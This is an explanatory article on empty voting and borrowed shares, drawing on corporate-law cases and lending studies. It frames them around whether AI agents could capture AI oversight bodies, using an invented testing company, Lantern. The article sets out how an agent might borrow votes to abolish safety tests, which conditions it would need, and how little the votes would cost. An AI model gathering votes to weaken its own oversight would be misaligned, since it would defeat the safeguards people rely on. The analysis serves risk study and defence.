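# Could AI agents capture oversight institutions with borrowed votes?

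## What is borrowed control, and why would it matter for AI oversight?

Borrowed control means holding decision rights briefly, without a lasting stake in the result. The best-known form comes from company law, where an investor can borrow shares, obtain their votes and then return the shares. Oversight institutions are bodies that can set limits on an AI developer or its systems, inspect them, or choose the people who do. Borrowed control could matter for these institutions because some of them get their authority from votes, and some votes can be transferred. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as trading, sending messages or voting, with little human direction. Such an agent might one day gather votes by borrowing them, on someone's orders or for its own ends.

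### Five days at an invented company

Suppose a company called Lantern tests AI models before their developers release them. Lantern has a million shares, each with one vote, and shareholders decide large questions by a majority of votes cast. Someone proposes dropping the test that developers find most burdensome. Holders of 320,000 shares oppose the proposal, holders of 280,000 support it, and the rest do not bother to vote, so it should fail.

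A trading firm now borrows 60,000 shares for five days from a pension fund that never votes, and votes them in favour of the proposal. The proposal passes by 340,000 votes to 320,000. The borrowed shares, six per cent of the total, decided the result, and the firm had no money in Lantern before or after the loan.

Five days are enough because of the record date, the day on which a company checks ownership to decide who may vote at a later meeting. Shares trade constantly, so somebody has to draw up a list of voters at a fixed moment. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders* provisions, part of the law that governs many large American companies, a share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, and the board may fix a record date between 10 and 60 days before the meeting. If Lantern's date falls thirty days ahead, the firm needs to hold the shares only on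 that day. It can vote four weeks later with shares it no longer has. The law professors Hu and Black (2006), in *The New Vote Buying*, call this record-date capture. (A Delaware board can also choose a later date for the right to vote, up to the day of the meeting itself, which narrows the gap.)

In share lending, the borrower becomes the owner of the shares, in return for collateral, a fee and a promise to return equivalent shares later. The votes pass with ownership, as the Bank of England's *The UK Money Markets Code* (2024) warns lenders. In the United States, the *Customer Protection* rule of FINRA, which regulates brokers, requires those who borrow their customers' shares to disclose the "loss of voting rights". Share borrowing is routine and mostly serves short-selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. The Bank of England code treats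 borrowing in order to vote as bad practice, but the code works only if people follow it, and a borrower's purpose is hard to see from outside.

The trading firm lacked an economic interest, which is what a holder gains or loses when the value of the institution changes, after all hedges are counted. A hedge is a second transaction that cancels the risk of the first. For instance, a shareholder can sign an equity swap, a contract that passes the gains and losses on the shares to a bank while the shareholder keeps the shares and their votes. The share loan similarly leaves the risk with the lender, because the borrower must return the same number of shares whatever their price and hand over any dividends paid in the meantime.

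The table shows what happens to several holders of 60,000 Lantern shares if the price falls by one dollar, leaving fees aside.

| Position | Votes | Result of a $1 fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary owner | 60,000 | Loses $60,000 |
| Lender, while the loan lasts | 0 | Loses $60,000 |
| Borrower who keeps the shares until returning them | 60,000 | Neither gains nor loses |
| Owner with a complete hedge | 60,000 | Neither gains nor loses |
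| Borrower who sells the shares short after the record date | 60,000 | Gains $60,000 |

The last three rows show empty voting, which means casting more votes than one's economic interest justifies. The bottom row is the worst case, because that voter profits from a decision that damages the company. Hu and Black add that a voter may also own something else whose value depends on the vote, such as shares in another company. An AI developer that borrowed Lantern shares might care a great deal about the test and not at all about Lantern's share price.

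### Why votes usually go with ownership

Shareholders collect only what remains after a company has paid its workers, lenders and suppliers. Better decisions leave more for them, so they have a reason to vote well. A larger holding brings more votes and a stronger reason to use them well. Hu and Black give two more reasons for tying votes to shares. Someone who thinks the managers are doing badly can buy enough shares to replace them, and managers can claim a right to run other people's property because the owners elected them.

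Evidence supports a general worry about separating votes from economic stakes. In the studies that Hu and Black review, American companies whose insiders hold more voting power than economic ownership tend to have a lower market value, and research in other countries has found similar results. But these studies concern founders and managers with lasting extra votes, so they don't measure the harm done by someone who borrows votes for five days. They also rely largely on the prices of the shares that outsiders trade, which could miss an offsetting gain in the value of the controlling block.

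Empty voting is not always harmful. Many owners never study the questions put to them, and Hu and Black accept that a loan can move votes to people who know more and will use them to challenge weak managers. Lantern's pension fund, for example, was contributing nothing to its oversight. But the votes go to whoever will pay the most to borrow them, so someone who wants the tests gone may outbid someone who wants them to be good.

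The argument from ownership is also weaker for an oversight institution than for an ordinary company. Hu and Black assume the aim is to make shareholders richer, and they expressly set aside everyone else's interests. Most people whom an unsafe AI model would hurt own no shares in Lantern. Even a loyal, long-term shareholder might vote to drop an expensive test. So a full economic interest would not guarantee good oversight, but without it share voting loses one of its few restraints.

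### The four steps

In borrowed control, someone obtains votes without taking on a lasting stake, uses them to pass a decision, and then returns them to their owner. The borrower benefits because the decision remains in force after the votes are returned. In a record-date capture, the borrower may return the shares before the meeting and vote afterwards, with the same result.

Borrowed control matters because a decision can outlast the votes that made it. A single vote can replace a board or abolish a test, and the change then stays in place until somebody gathers enough votes to undo it. If Lantern's shareholders had to renew the change every day, the firm would have to keep paying to borrow votes.

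Borrowing shares is only one way to gain votes without a matching financial stake. An owner can hedge away the financial risk of their shares and keep the votes, and in some organisations a short-lived membership would serve the same purpose as a share loan. A trader can also buy shares just before the record date and sell them just after. Hu and Black class this as nearly empty voting, since the buyer carries the risk for only a few days and can hedge most of it.

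That last case resembles a permanent purchase, but the two differ in who bears the consequences. Someone who buys 60,000 Lantern shares and keeps them will lose money if customers stop trusting Lantern's tests, whereas a borrower will have returned the shares by then. The purchase may still be bad for safety, and a rich buyer may not mind the loss.

A briber pays a director or shareholder to decide differently, and that person betrays a duty or sells a judgement. By contrast, the pension fund that lent its shares to the trading firm made no promise about how to vote and may not have known that a vote was coming. This is one reason the law struggled with the practice. When Hu and Black wrote, American courts in vote-buying cases looked for a shareholder who had agreed to vote as directed in return for a private benefit, and a loan or a hedge often involves no such shareholder. Lobbying also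 differs from borrowed control, because the lobbyist has to persuade people who remain free to refuse.

Borrowing votes differs from hacking, which AI agents have already done. In August 2026 TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* described an intrusion into a large AI infrastructure platform that an autonomous system carried out from start to finish. Unlike that intruder, a vote borrower follows the system's rules, so an auditor who recounted Lantern's ballots would find every one of them valid. A different voting rule might have saved the test, but better computer security would not have.

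### What must be true for an AI agent to succeed

Five things have to hold at once.

1. The institution must have transferable votes. An agency run by appointed officials offers nothing to borrow. Membership bodies fall somewhere in between: under the Delaware Code, each member of a corporation without shares has one vote by default, so an intruder would need many memberships instead of one large block.

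2. The agent must be able to obtain enough votes. How many that takes depends on turnout and on how evenly the other voters split, and the price depends on the lending market.

3. The agent must be able to hold the votes or direct whoever does. It need not be a shareholder in its own name if a company or a person votes as it instructs.

4. The decision must matter. Shareholders commonly elect directors and approve mergers, but they do not run safety tests, and a purely advisory vote leaves everything as it was.

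5. Nobody must reverse the decision in time. Lantern's shareholders could restore the test at their next meeting. They could not recall a model whose developer had released it for anyone to download in the meantime.

The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because control does not require half of all the shares. Hu and Black use a standard measure of voting power, the Shapley value, which is the chance that a voter decides the result if voters join one side in random order. If one holder has a fraction *x* of the votes, less than half, and many tiny holders share the rest, the large holder's Shapley value is *x*/(1 − *x*). A holder with 20 per cent of the votes would decide the result a quarter of the time, and one with 40 per cent would decide it two-thirds of the time. As the large holder approaches a majority, the small holders' votes become worth less to them, so they have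 less reason to refuse a modest price.

By the same formula, the trading firm, with 60,000 of the 660,000 votes cast at Lantern, had only a one-in-ten chance of casting the deciding votes if the voters were lined up in random order. It won because the other voters were nearly evenly split and it borrowed shares from a fund that would not have voted. Knowing how others will vote can therefore substitute for holding many more shares.

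The third condition, directing votes, is already close to ordinary practice. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* discusses Proxy IQ, an AI system that the bank JPMorgan has brought into its shareholder voting. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* notes proposals for AI proxies to vote on behalf of investment funds. In both cases the AI would act under authority that somebody had given it. An agent that acquired votes without instructions would differ from these cases both legally and practically.

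All five conditions are necessary, so a defence has to prevent only one of them. An institution that cannot stop share lending may still be able to delay its decisions until shareholders have had time to respond.

### What is known and what is extrapolated

The worry connects two largely separate bodies of research. Lawyers and financial economists have studied the separation of votes from ownership for at least two decades. Hu and Black compiled over twenty confirmed or rumoured examples of a broader group of practices that also includes hidden ownership. The examples involved hedge funds, companies, families and individual investors. Computer scientists have begun to study what happens when AI agents take part in collective decisions. They have focused mostly on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on decisions that software may carry out automatically.

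In that second literature, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains (2026)* lists vote manipulation and concentrated influence among the dangers of agents in DAOs, alongside Sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many. It also predicts that agents will help by reading proposals and voting on time where people forget to. *Toward Web 4.0 (2026)* describes a possible safeguard, a cap on the share of voting power that AI agents may hold, but finds that no current DAO enforces one. It also cites research that puts average participation in DAO votes at 6.3 per cent, which suggests that few votes might be enough to decide an outcome.

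These are arguments about what could happen. No publicly documented case appears to involve an AI agent borrowing votes on its own initiative to capture any institution, including one that oversees AI. Attacks on blockchain voting continue. Faridi (2026), in *Ethereum Based DeFi Lending Protocol Term Finance Suffers Setback As Governance Exploit*, reported that an unnamed attacker had manipulated a lending platform's governance system that August, at an estimated cost of $8.5 million. The fact that the attacker is unnamed is not evidence that an AI agent acted autonomously.

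AI agents still rarely have a formal role in governance. *Web3 x AI Agents (2025)* classified 855 blockchain projects involving AI agents, 750 of which had a usable description. Only ten described agents as participants in governance, including a voting delegate called Governatooorr. The projects wrote these descriptions themselves, so they are better evidence of what developers want to build than of how agents have used votes.

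## How have investors cast votes without a matching stake?

The recorded cases involve human investors. Many are hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds that are free to borrow, bet on falling prices and trade complex contracts. Almost all the examples Hu and Black collected date from 2002 or later. Voting without a matching stake was an old idea, but equity swaps, a growing share-lending market and more than a trillion dollars in hedge funds had made it cheap to do on a large scale.

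Hu and Black classify these investors by what they own. An investor may hold shares in the company holding the vote. It may also hold what Hu and Black call coupled assets, which are contracts, such as swaps or share loans, whose value follows those shares. The shares and contracts together make up the investor's economic interest in the company. Holdings outside the company, such as shares in a takeover target, also count and can outweigh that interest.

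Some simple algebra shows how the pieces combine. Suppose a decision changes the value of the whole company by *V*. A voter holds a fraction *s* of the shares, has passed the risk on a fraction *h* to somebody else, and gains *G* on its outside holdings. Its total gain or loss is

(*s* − *h*) × *V* + *G*

but its votes depend on *s* alone. For an ordinary shareholder, *h* and *G* are both zero, so a decision that harms the company also harms the voter. If *h* equals *s*, the company's fate makes no difference to the voter's shareholding. If *h* is larger than *s*, the economic interest is negative and the voter's position in the company gains value when the company loses it. A large enough *G* can have the same effect. For a borrower, *h* includes all the borrowed shares.

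### Borrowing over the record date

In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey Partners owned about 1 per cent of British Land, a large British property company. Laxey wanted to break the company up and opposed the re-election of its chairman. Just before the record date it borrowed almost 42 million shares, and at the annual meeting it voted over 9 per cent of the company's shares. Hu and Black call this the first publicly reported record-date capture, although one newspaper account suggested that Laxey had used other methods too.

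*The Times* reported that July that Laxey was facing defeat, and British Land was not broken up. The following January, its chairman was still complaining in the *Financial Times* about Laxey's "rent-a-vote" strategy. One of the lenders was Hermes, a fund manager known for campaigning for better corporate governance. Hermes had not realised that its shares were going to Laxey, and it apologised.

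In the algebra above, Laxey's *s* was about 9 per cent and its *h* about 8, which left a small but positive stake. Laxey would therefore profit along with other shareholders if a break-up raised the share price, so Hu and Black treat the case as a possible example of useful empty voting. An investor with 1 per cent of a company pays the whole cost of a campaign against its managers but collects only 1 per cent of the benefit, so few investors bother. Extra votes make the effort more worthwhile. But if the break-up went badly, Laxey stood to lose only about a ninth as much per vote as an ordinary shareholder.

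### Selling after the record date

A voter who sells every share after the record date but still votes has even less reason to vote carefully. In 1983 Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, leading scholars of company law, argued that someone who bought shares the day before an election and sold them the day after would bear the election's effect on the price. Hu and Black reply that this confuses the election date with the record date. The buyer needs to hold the shares only on the record date, when news about the company is no more likely than on any other day, and can sell them long before the result.

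A voter who goes further and sells short to profit from a fall in the price also has an advantage over other traders, because the voter knows how a large block of votes will be cast.

Something like this seems to have happened in Hong Kong in early 2006. Henderson Land, a property company, offered to buy out the outside shareholders of its affiliate Henderson Investment, who held 25 per cent of the shares. Most of them favoured the offer, and the share price rose in expectation of the buyout. But Hong Kong law let the holders of a tenth of those outside shares, or about 2.5 per cent of the whole company, block it. To general surprise, 2.7 per cent voted against. The buyout failed, and the share price fell 17 per cent the day after the announcement.

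Hu and Black's *Empty Voting and Hidden (Morphable) Ownership* (2006), a companion article for practising lawyers, gives the vote counts. Opponents cast 75.5 million votes, at least 72 million of them from a single hedge fund. On these figures, blocking the buyout took about 70 million votes, so that fund may have been able to stop it alone. One or more funds appear to have borrowed shares before the record date, voted against the buyout and then sold the shares short. This account comes from press reports that did not name the fund, so its details are less certain than those of the British Land case.

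If the account is right, borrowed votes decided the outcome because the threshold for blocking the buyout was so low. Hong Kong's rule gave a small minority a veto to protect outside shareholders from a dominant owner. This also meant that someone could defeat the buyout by borrowing only one share in forty.

### Buying shares and hedging the risk

An investor can reach much the same position without borrowing votes, by buying shares and then passing their risk to a bank. The best-known example began in July 2004, when the American drug maker Mylan Laboratories agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals with Mylan shares. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's (2009) summary of a regulator's later order, the hedge fund Perry Corp. bought King shares and sold Mylan shares short, which is a common way to bet that a merger will go through.

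Perry owned seven million King shares and, by Hu and Black's account, stood to make $28 million if the merger with Mylan closed. But Mylan's share price had dropped sharply on the news, and its shareholders still had to approve the deal. Perry therefore bought 9.9 per cent of Mylan, or 26.6 million shares according to FDAnews' *Mylan's Biggest Holder Set to Unload Shares* (2005), and became its largest shareholder. It used swaps and other contracts to cancel the risk of owning the shares.

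Without the hedge, a fall of about $1.05 in Mylan's share price would have wiped out the whole $28 million. The hedge left Perry with 9.9 per cent of the votes and no net stake in Mylan. Its King shares made its overall interest negative, since the more Mylan overpaid for King, the more Perry would gain.

Carl Icahn, an investor who also owned a large block of Mylan shares, opposed the merger and sued. He claimed that Perry and other funds together held 19 per cent of the votes with no economic interest behind them. Mylan abandoned the merger in February 2005 because of accounting problems at King, so nobody learned whether those votes would have carried it. The lawsuit no longer had a purpose, and Perry sold its shares.

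In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Perry had failed to report its holding in Mylan properly. Haas (2009) explains in *SEC Resolves Empty Voting Action Involving King-Mylan Merger* that the dispute was over which form Perry should have filed, and how soon. Perry admitted nothing and paid a fine of $150,000, about 0.5% of the profit it had hoped to make. The law firm Hunton & Williams pointed out that the SEC's order described Perry as "essentially buying votes" but did not challenge the practice itself.

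Options, like swaps, can let investors keep votes while shedding the risk of owning shares. In a 2002 battle over the Australian retailer Coles Myer, the investor Solomon Lew held 3 per cent of the shares and bought another 4 per cent, using options to hedge the risk on the additional shares. Company executives often use a milder version called a collar. If the shares trade at $50, an executive might arrange to avoid any further loss below $45 and give up any gain above $60, while keeping every vote. Hu and Black cite a 2001 study in which senior American executives who used collars covered 36 per cent of their holdings on average and cut their economic ownership by a quarter. Most of them wanted to reduce risk and delay taxes, but collars affect their incentives as voters in a similar way.

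Investors can also use their votes in one company to benefit their holdings elsewhere. When the French insurer AXA agreed to buy the American insurer MONY in 2004, it issued bonds that holders could exchange for cheap AXA shares only if the purchase succeeded. Bondholders apparently bought MONY shares to vote for the deal, and investors who had bet against the bonds bought MONY shares to vote against it. Neither group had much reason to care whether the deal was good for MONY.

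Sometimes an outside holding strengthens a voter's reason to do the right thing. In 2005 two hedge funds with 8 per cent of Deutsche Börse, the German stock-exchange company, opposed its bid for the London Stock Exchange, which it later dropped. Certain funds, perhaps the same ones, also sold the London exchange's shares short. A fund with both positions would gain on each if a bad bid collapsed, so it would have more reason to pay for a campaign. But if its short position had been much larger than its stake in Deutsche Börse, it would have wanted to defeat a good bid as well.

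### Keeping votes in reserve

Hidden ownership is the reverse of empty voting. The investor carries the financial risk of the shares without formally holding the votes, but can often get the votes when it wants them. Perry did this too, at Rubicon, a New Zealand company.

On 31 May 2001 Perry sold 31 million Rubicon shares to two banks, Deutsche Bank and UBS Warburg. On the same day it signed swaps under which the banks would pay it any gains on those shares and it would cover any losses. Perry then announced that it no longer held 5 per cent of Rubicon, the level at which New Zealand required disclosure. On 11 July 2002 it unexpectedly disclosed a 16 per cent holding. It had ended the swaps and bought the shares back just in time for the annual meeting.

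Perry had no contractual right to the shares, but it could be fairly sure of getting them. The banks owed Perry any rise in Rubicon's price, and the obvious way to cover that risk was to keep the shares they had just bought. Few Rubicon shares changed hands, so other ways of covering it would have been expensive. Once the swaps ended, the banks no longer needed the shares and had good reason to sell them to Perry, a client they wanted to please.

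Another large shareholder challenged Perry's right to vote. Hu and Black recount that Perry lost at trial and won on appeal. The Court of Appeal accepted that the banks were "almost certain" to sell the shares back if they still had them, but held that Perry had not needed to disclose the swaps. The court later refused permission for a further appeal.

Perry's financial stake in Rubicon matched its votes at the meeting, so it was not an empty voter. The case matters for borrowed control because a large block of votes disappeared from view for a year and reappeared when an election was due. During that year, any shares the banks kept carried votes with no economic interest behind them.

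A bank may also decline to end a swap when its client wants to vote. In 2006 the retailer Sears Holdings tried to buy out the minority shareholders of its Canadian subsidiary, and a hedge fund asked Scotiabank to end a swap so that the fund could vote against the offer. Scotiabank, which was managing the offer for Sears Holdings, refused and committed its own shares in support of the offer, which made it an empty voter.

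### The Masimo allegations

A more recent accusation came from a fight over the board of Masimo, an American medical technology company. *Empty voting*, a Bloomberg column (Levine, 2024), quotes a letter from Politan Capital Management, a hedge fund that was challenging Masimo's chairman, Joe Kiani. Politan wrote that a brokerage linked to a friend of Kiani had voted about 9.9 per cent of Masimo's shares for the company's candidates. This was several times the stake the friend had publicly reported.

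Politan based its case on the timing. The extra shares had built up at the brokerage before the record date and left straight afterwards. Matching numbers had moved in and out of firms that lend shares, and short-selling of Masimo had risen by a similar amount. Politan thought it "likely" that the investor had bought shares for their votes while borrowing and selling an equal number to offset the risk of owning them. But Politan was one side in a bitter contest, and the pattern it inferred this from does not establish who made which trades or why.

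Levine, a former mergers lawyer, doubts that this happens often in the United States. A fund that spends heavily on a campaign usually wants a larger financial stake, because that is how it profits from winning. He also has the impression that American lending desks will lend shares to short-sellers but not to people who want to vote them. He isn't sure he has ever heard of a simple borrow-and-vote case there, though lending records from the late 1990s show a small rise in borrowing on American record dates.

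Even if Levine is right about the lending desks, a lender that refused to lend shares for voting would stop investors from borrowing votes directly, but not from using the method that Politan described. In that method, the investor votes shares it bought in the market and borrows a separate batch to sell short. To the lending desk this is an ordinary short sale, which it is willing to lend for. Levine accepts that this version is clearly feasible in the United States.

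### What Delaware courts count as vote buying

Delaware judges have been ruling on bought votes since at least 1937, when a court refused to count 224 shares whose holders were paid to hand them to a committee. The modern rule comes from the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982). Texas International Airlines wanted to reorganise under a new parent company, and a shareholder called Jet Capital had enough shares of one class to veto the plan. Jet Capital agreed that the plan was good for the airline but opposed it because Jet Capital would have faced a tax bill of about $800,000. The airline lent Jet Capital $3.3 million on generous terms to avoid the tax, and Jet Capital dropped its opposition.

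The court classed the loan as vote buying, which it defined as an agreement in which a shareholder receives a personal benefit and "votes as directed by the offeror". Older judgments had struck down such deals because the buyer might be trying to defraud or disenfranchise the other shareholders, and because each shareholder was entitled to rely on the independent judgement of the rest. But the airline's directors had set up an independent committee to negotiate the loan. The company had disclosed the terms and made the loan conditional on the approval of the other shareholders, who voted for it overwhelmingly.

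The court in *Schreiber v. Carney* decided that vote buying is not automatically illegal. According to LSD.Law's *Schreiber v. Carney Law School Study Guide*, a court may cancel such a deal after examining its fairness and purpose, and approval by shareholders with no interest in the deal can cure the problem. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Defines Illegal Vote Buying* summarises a 2008 decision, *Portnoy v. Cryo-Cell*, as similarly allowing deals between a company and a shareholder who agrees to support management, generally if the company announces them publicly. In *Schreiber* the other shareholders knew the terms of the bargain and could have rejected it, but shareholders have no such chance when someone quietly borrows or hedges shares before a record date.

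In *Crown EMAK Partners, LLC v. Kurz* (2010), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a purchase that an individual made with his own money. Two groups were fighting for control of EMAK Worldwide, a small Los Angeles company, by collecting written consents from shareholders. On Friday 18 December 2009, the group that included Donald Kurz, a director, was 116,325 votes short and had a Monday deadline. Peter Boutros, a former employee with 175,000 shares, had just told Kurz that he would back the other side.

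By Sunday Boutros had changed his mind. Kurz paid him $225,000, which Kurz understood to cover 150,000 shares at $1.50 each, when the market price was about 95 cents. The premium of roughly $82,500 gives some idea of what the votes were worth to Kurz. An agreement with EMAK barred Boutros from transferring the shares until March 2011, so he also gave Kurz an irrevocable proxy, a permanent authority to vote them.

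The trial judge examined the deal closely because it had supplied the deciding votes. He found no fraud, since Boutros had a lawyer, knew about the contest and bargained over the price. He also found that Kurz now carried the whole financial risk and would be left with "a paper souvenir" if EMAK went bankrupt. The Supreme Court agreed that this was not improper vote buying, because Boutros had transferred the economic interest along with the votes.

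Because of that finding, the shares could not be voted, and Kurz's group fell short. Kurz had argued that he had not broken the ban on transfers, because he had bought only what Boutros was free to sell, then or later. The Supreme Court answered that if he had already received both the votes and the full economic interest, a transfer had taken place. The rival group also failed, because its plan to shrink the board conflicted with Delaware law.

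### Why loans and hedges often escape

The definition in *Schreiber* does not fit Perry's purchase of Mylan shares. As Hu and Black explain, a hedging voter first acquires full ownership of the shares and then hedges away the economic interest. Both steps are routine, and nobody sells a vote in either. A share lender, such as Lantern's pension fund, also makes no promise about the vote.

*Crown EMAK* is a better starting point for a challenge because the judges asked whether votes and economic interest matched. Perry would have done badly on that test. The Delaware Supreme Court quoted Hu and Black's definitions with approval. It also read a 2009 change to Delaware law, which let boards set a later record date for voting, as reflecting a policy against separating votes from ownership. But Kurz's economic interests matched his votes, so the court did not have to decide how to treat votes whose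 holder had no stake. Fourteen years later, Levine still saw no American requirement that a shareholder's economic interest match its votes.

Another Delaware principle could in theory stop people from selling shares after the record date and keeping the vote. The courts presume that a seller passes on all the rights in a share, including those tied to a past record date, and that the seller will sign a proxy if the buyer asks. That works when the two sides know each other, as Kurz and Boutros did. But a buyer on a stock exchange normally doesn't know who sold the shares, so can't ask the seller for a proxy.

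A court can act only after someone notices the problem and sues. The trial judge in *Crown EMAK* also thought that purchases by outsiders deserved review only if they changed the result. Both sides in that case knew about the disputed shares almost at once, but the final ruling came four months after the weekend when Kurz bought them.

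## What does it cost to borrow enough votes to win?

Donald Kurz paid about 55 cents a share above the market price for the EMAK votes. Borrowed votes usually cost far less, because the borrower pays only for the use of the shares:

fee = shares × share price × annual lending rate × days / 365

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $50 each. Holders of 33 million plan to vote against a proposal, and holders of 27 million plan to vote for it. Holders of the other 40 million will not vote. Someone who wants the proposal to pass has to close a gap of 6 million votes.

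If the shares come from people who would not have voted, the borrower needs slightly more than 6 million, worth $300 million. At a lending rate of 0.5 per cent a year, borrowing them for five days costs about $20,500, or a third of a cent per vote. Shares from supporters do not change the margin. Shares from opponents are twice as useful as those from non-voters, since each one removes a vote against the proposal and adds one for it, so the borrower would need slightly more than 3 million, at a cost of about $10,300.

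A borrower who goes through a broker usually can't choose which shareholders lend the shares. If the lenders were representative of this company's shareholders, each borrowed share would close the gap by 1.06 votes on average, and the borrower would need about 5.7 million shares.

The assumed rate is realistic. Aggarwal, Saffi and Sturgess found in *The Role of Institutional Investors in Voting* that borrowing American shares cost an average of 0.48 per cent a year between 2007 and 2009. Low turnout also helps the borrower, whose 6 per cent of the shares supplies 9 per cent of the votes cast. Investors seem to notice this effect. In a study described by CERF (2025), a finance research centre at Cambridge, they paid more for voting rights at companies with persistently low turnout.

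### What borrowers have paid

In *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (2007), Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues separated borrowing for votes from ordinary short-selling by comparing share borrowing on the record date, which determines who can vote, with borrowing on other days. Short-sellers have no obvious reason to prefer the record date, so if borrowing jumps that day and then drops back, the extra borrowers probably wanted votes.

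The researchers studied loans made by a large American custodian bank, which holds securities for investors, in the year to October 1999. They compared each of 6,764 record dates with the ten trading days on either side. The bank's loans rose from an average of 0.22 per cent of a company's shares to 0.275 per cent on the record date, far more than normal daily variation could explain. The increase was almost twice as big among the roughly 3,000 largest companies.

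The price of borrowing shares hardly rose on the 2,318 record dates where the researchers could make a fair comparison. The annual lending rate went up by 0.0064 percentage points, or about 18 cents a day for each million dollars' worth of shares, and the increase could have been chance. Christoffersen and colleagues concluded that the average vote sells for zero. The borrower pays the normal fee for the shares but nothing extra for the votes.

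Borrowing on the record date rose more at companies whose shares had a wide gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, a common sign that some traders know much more than others. It also rose more at companies whose returns had lagged behind their industry, by an average of 0.15 per cent of the shares, compared with 0.09 per cent elsewhere. Close votes drew extra borrowing only at these weaker companies. In Britain, the researchers found a clear rise before extraordinary meetings, which companies call for unusual business, and little before annual ones.

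Management tended to do worse in votes where borrowing rose most. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that shareholders who don't know how to vote are letting better-informed investors do it for them. But the researchers couldn't see how anyone had voted the borrowed shares. The arrangement also helps lenders only if the borrowers want the same things they do.

A zero price for the average vote is also weak evidence of what votes would cost in a large campaign. The increase at this one bank was 0.055 per cent of a company's shares, and the borrower in the invented case needs about a hundred times as much. Laxey borrowed 8 per cent of British Land's shares, which shows that borrowing on that scale is possible, but not that it is free.

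### Why a deciding vote can cost nothing

Suppose the proposal would lower the share price by $1. A woman with 1,000 shares would lose $1,000 if it passed. But if her votes have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, keeping them is worth about ten cents to her, and she might as well lend the shares for any fee above that. If enough small owners reason the same way, the borrower gets its 6 million votes. The lenders then collect $20,500 in fees but lose $6 million on their shares, and all shareholders together lose $100 million.

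A single owner of all 6 million shares should refuse any fee below $6 million, because its votes would decide the result. The price therefore depends on how widely the shares are spread among lenders, and on whether the lenders realise that someone is collecting votes. A large fund whose agent lends shares to brokers every day may know no more about this than the woman with 1,000 shares.

Competition between lenders also keeps the price down. In Aggarwal and colleagues' data, investors offered an average of 23.8 per cent of a company's shares for lending, and borrowers took only 4.1 per cent. A lender who tried to charge for the vote would lose business to one who didn't, so Aggarwal and colleagues think the lending fee is a poor guide to what votes are worth.

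*The Voting Premium* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2026) models one large investor and many small ones who disagree about a proposal. The large investor buys shares to pull the result towards its own view. Once it holds enough to decide the result, one more vote is worth nothing to it, even though the votes it already has are very valuable. Levit and colleagues also show that when votes trade separately from shares, as they do in share lending, a vote can cost nothing even while stock market buyers pay extra for shares that carry one.

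### Lenders who want their votes back

Lenders can usually end a loan whenever they like, and many do so before a vote. Aggarwal and colleagues tracked this using daily records from 125 custodians and 32 prime brokers, the firms that lend to hedge funds, which together covered more than 85 per cent of the market. Across 7,415 record dates, the shares available to borrow fell from 24.09 per cent of a company a month beforehand to 22.16 per cent on the day, then returned to normal the next day. The drop was almost 40 per cent larger when the ballot included a merger or a fight for control of the board.

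The researchers also estimated that the lending rate would have to reach 2.68 per cent a year before lenders stopped withdrawing shares, whereas borrowers valued the votes at only 1.11 per cent a year. So the typical lender cares more about voting than the typical borrower does. But a borrower with a lot to gain elsewhere isn't typical, and even at 2.68 per cent, borrowing the 6 million shares for five days would cost only about $110,000.

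*(Re)call of Duty* (Li and Zhu, 2025) provides more recent figures, for American mutual funds from 2019 to 2024. Funds were 1.3 percentage points more likely to recall shares they had lent in a quarter with a shareholder vote than in one without. Recall rates differed much more between funds. Compared with funds that had no stated policy, rates were 10.3 points higher at funds with a stated policy of recalling shares to vote and 4.3 points lower at funds that generally don't recall.

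Li and Zhu then estimated that if the recalled shares had stayed on loan, 11 to 12 per cent of the management proposals that narrowly failed would have passed, and 10.5 to 14.5 per cent of the shareholder proposals that narrowly passed would have failed. Recall can therefore change results, at least when the vote is close. Since July 2023, American funds have had to publish how many shares they left on loan at each record date, so their investors can see which votes they gave up.

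Index funds, which hold every stock in a market index, are among the biggest lenders of shares. They compete on low fees, and *Long‐term value versus short‐term profits* points out that this gives them a strong reason to earn money from lending. In August 2019 the SEC issued guidance that gave funds more freedom to leave shares on loan during votes. Joshua Mitts, Edwin Hu (not the Hu of Hu and Black) and Haley Sylvester compared companies with high and low index fund ownership. According to Mitts's summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Price of Your Vote* (2021), index funds recalled fewer shares after the guidance, mainly at companies where they were large owners.

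Pierson (2021), in a commentary for the data company S&P Global, disputed the study's main example, the video-game retailer GameStop. The study measured shares available for lending as a proportion of all the company's shares. GameStop had bought back 22.6 million of its own shares, so the proportion rose even though the number available fell. Pierson accepted that general trends over time could not fully explain the results, because the study had compared two groups of companies. The criticism therefore undermines the example more than the finding. Li and Zhu's data can't settle the matter because they start in the same quarter as the guidance.

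Even a lender that wants to vote has to decide whether to recall its shares with little information about what is on the ballot. Companies usually send out the ballot papers after the record date, and by then it is too late to recall the shares. In a study that Christoffersen and colleagues cite, the papers went out about three weeks after the record date.

### When shares are scarce

For most companies, borrowing more shares doesn't raise the lending rate, according to Christoffersen and colleagues, but the rate climbs steeply once the shares available to lend run low. In the 2007–2009 data, about 9 per cent of companies had shares that cost more than 1 per cent a year to borrow. These scarce shares cost 4.29 per cent on average, compared with 0.09 per cent for the rest.

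The rate can exceed 100 per cent a year. New borrowers of GameStop shares paid more than that on average in the weeks after the record date of 20 April 2020. Investors had 55 million of the company's shares available for lending in August 2019 and just under 40 million by the record date. Pierson thinks that some hedge funds made the shortage worse by recalling their shares to vote.

The table applies these rates to the 6 million shares in the invented case.

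| Annual lending rate | Five days | Thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.093% (ordinary shares, Aggarwal and colleagues) | $3,800 | $22,900 |
| 0.5% (the invented case) | $20,500 | $123,300 |
| 4.29% (scarce shares, Aggarwal and colleagues) | $176,300 | $1.1 million |
| 100% (GameStop, Pierson) | $4.1 million | $24.7 million |

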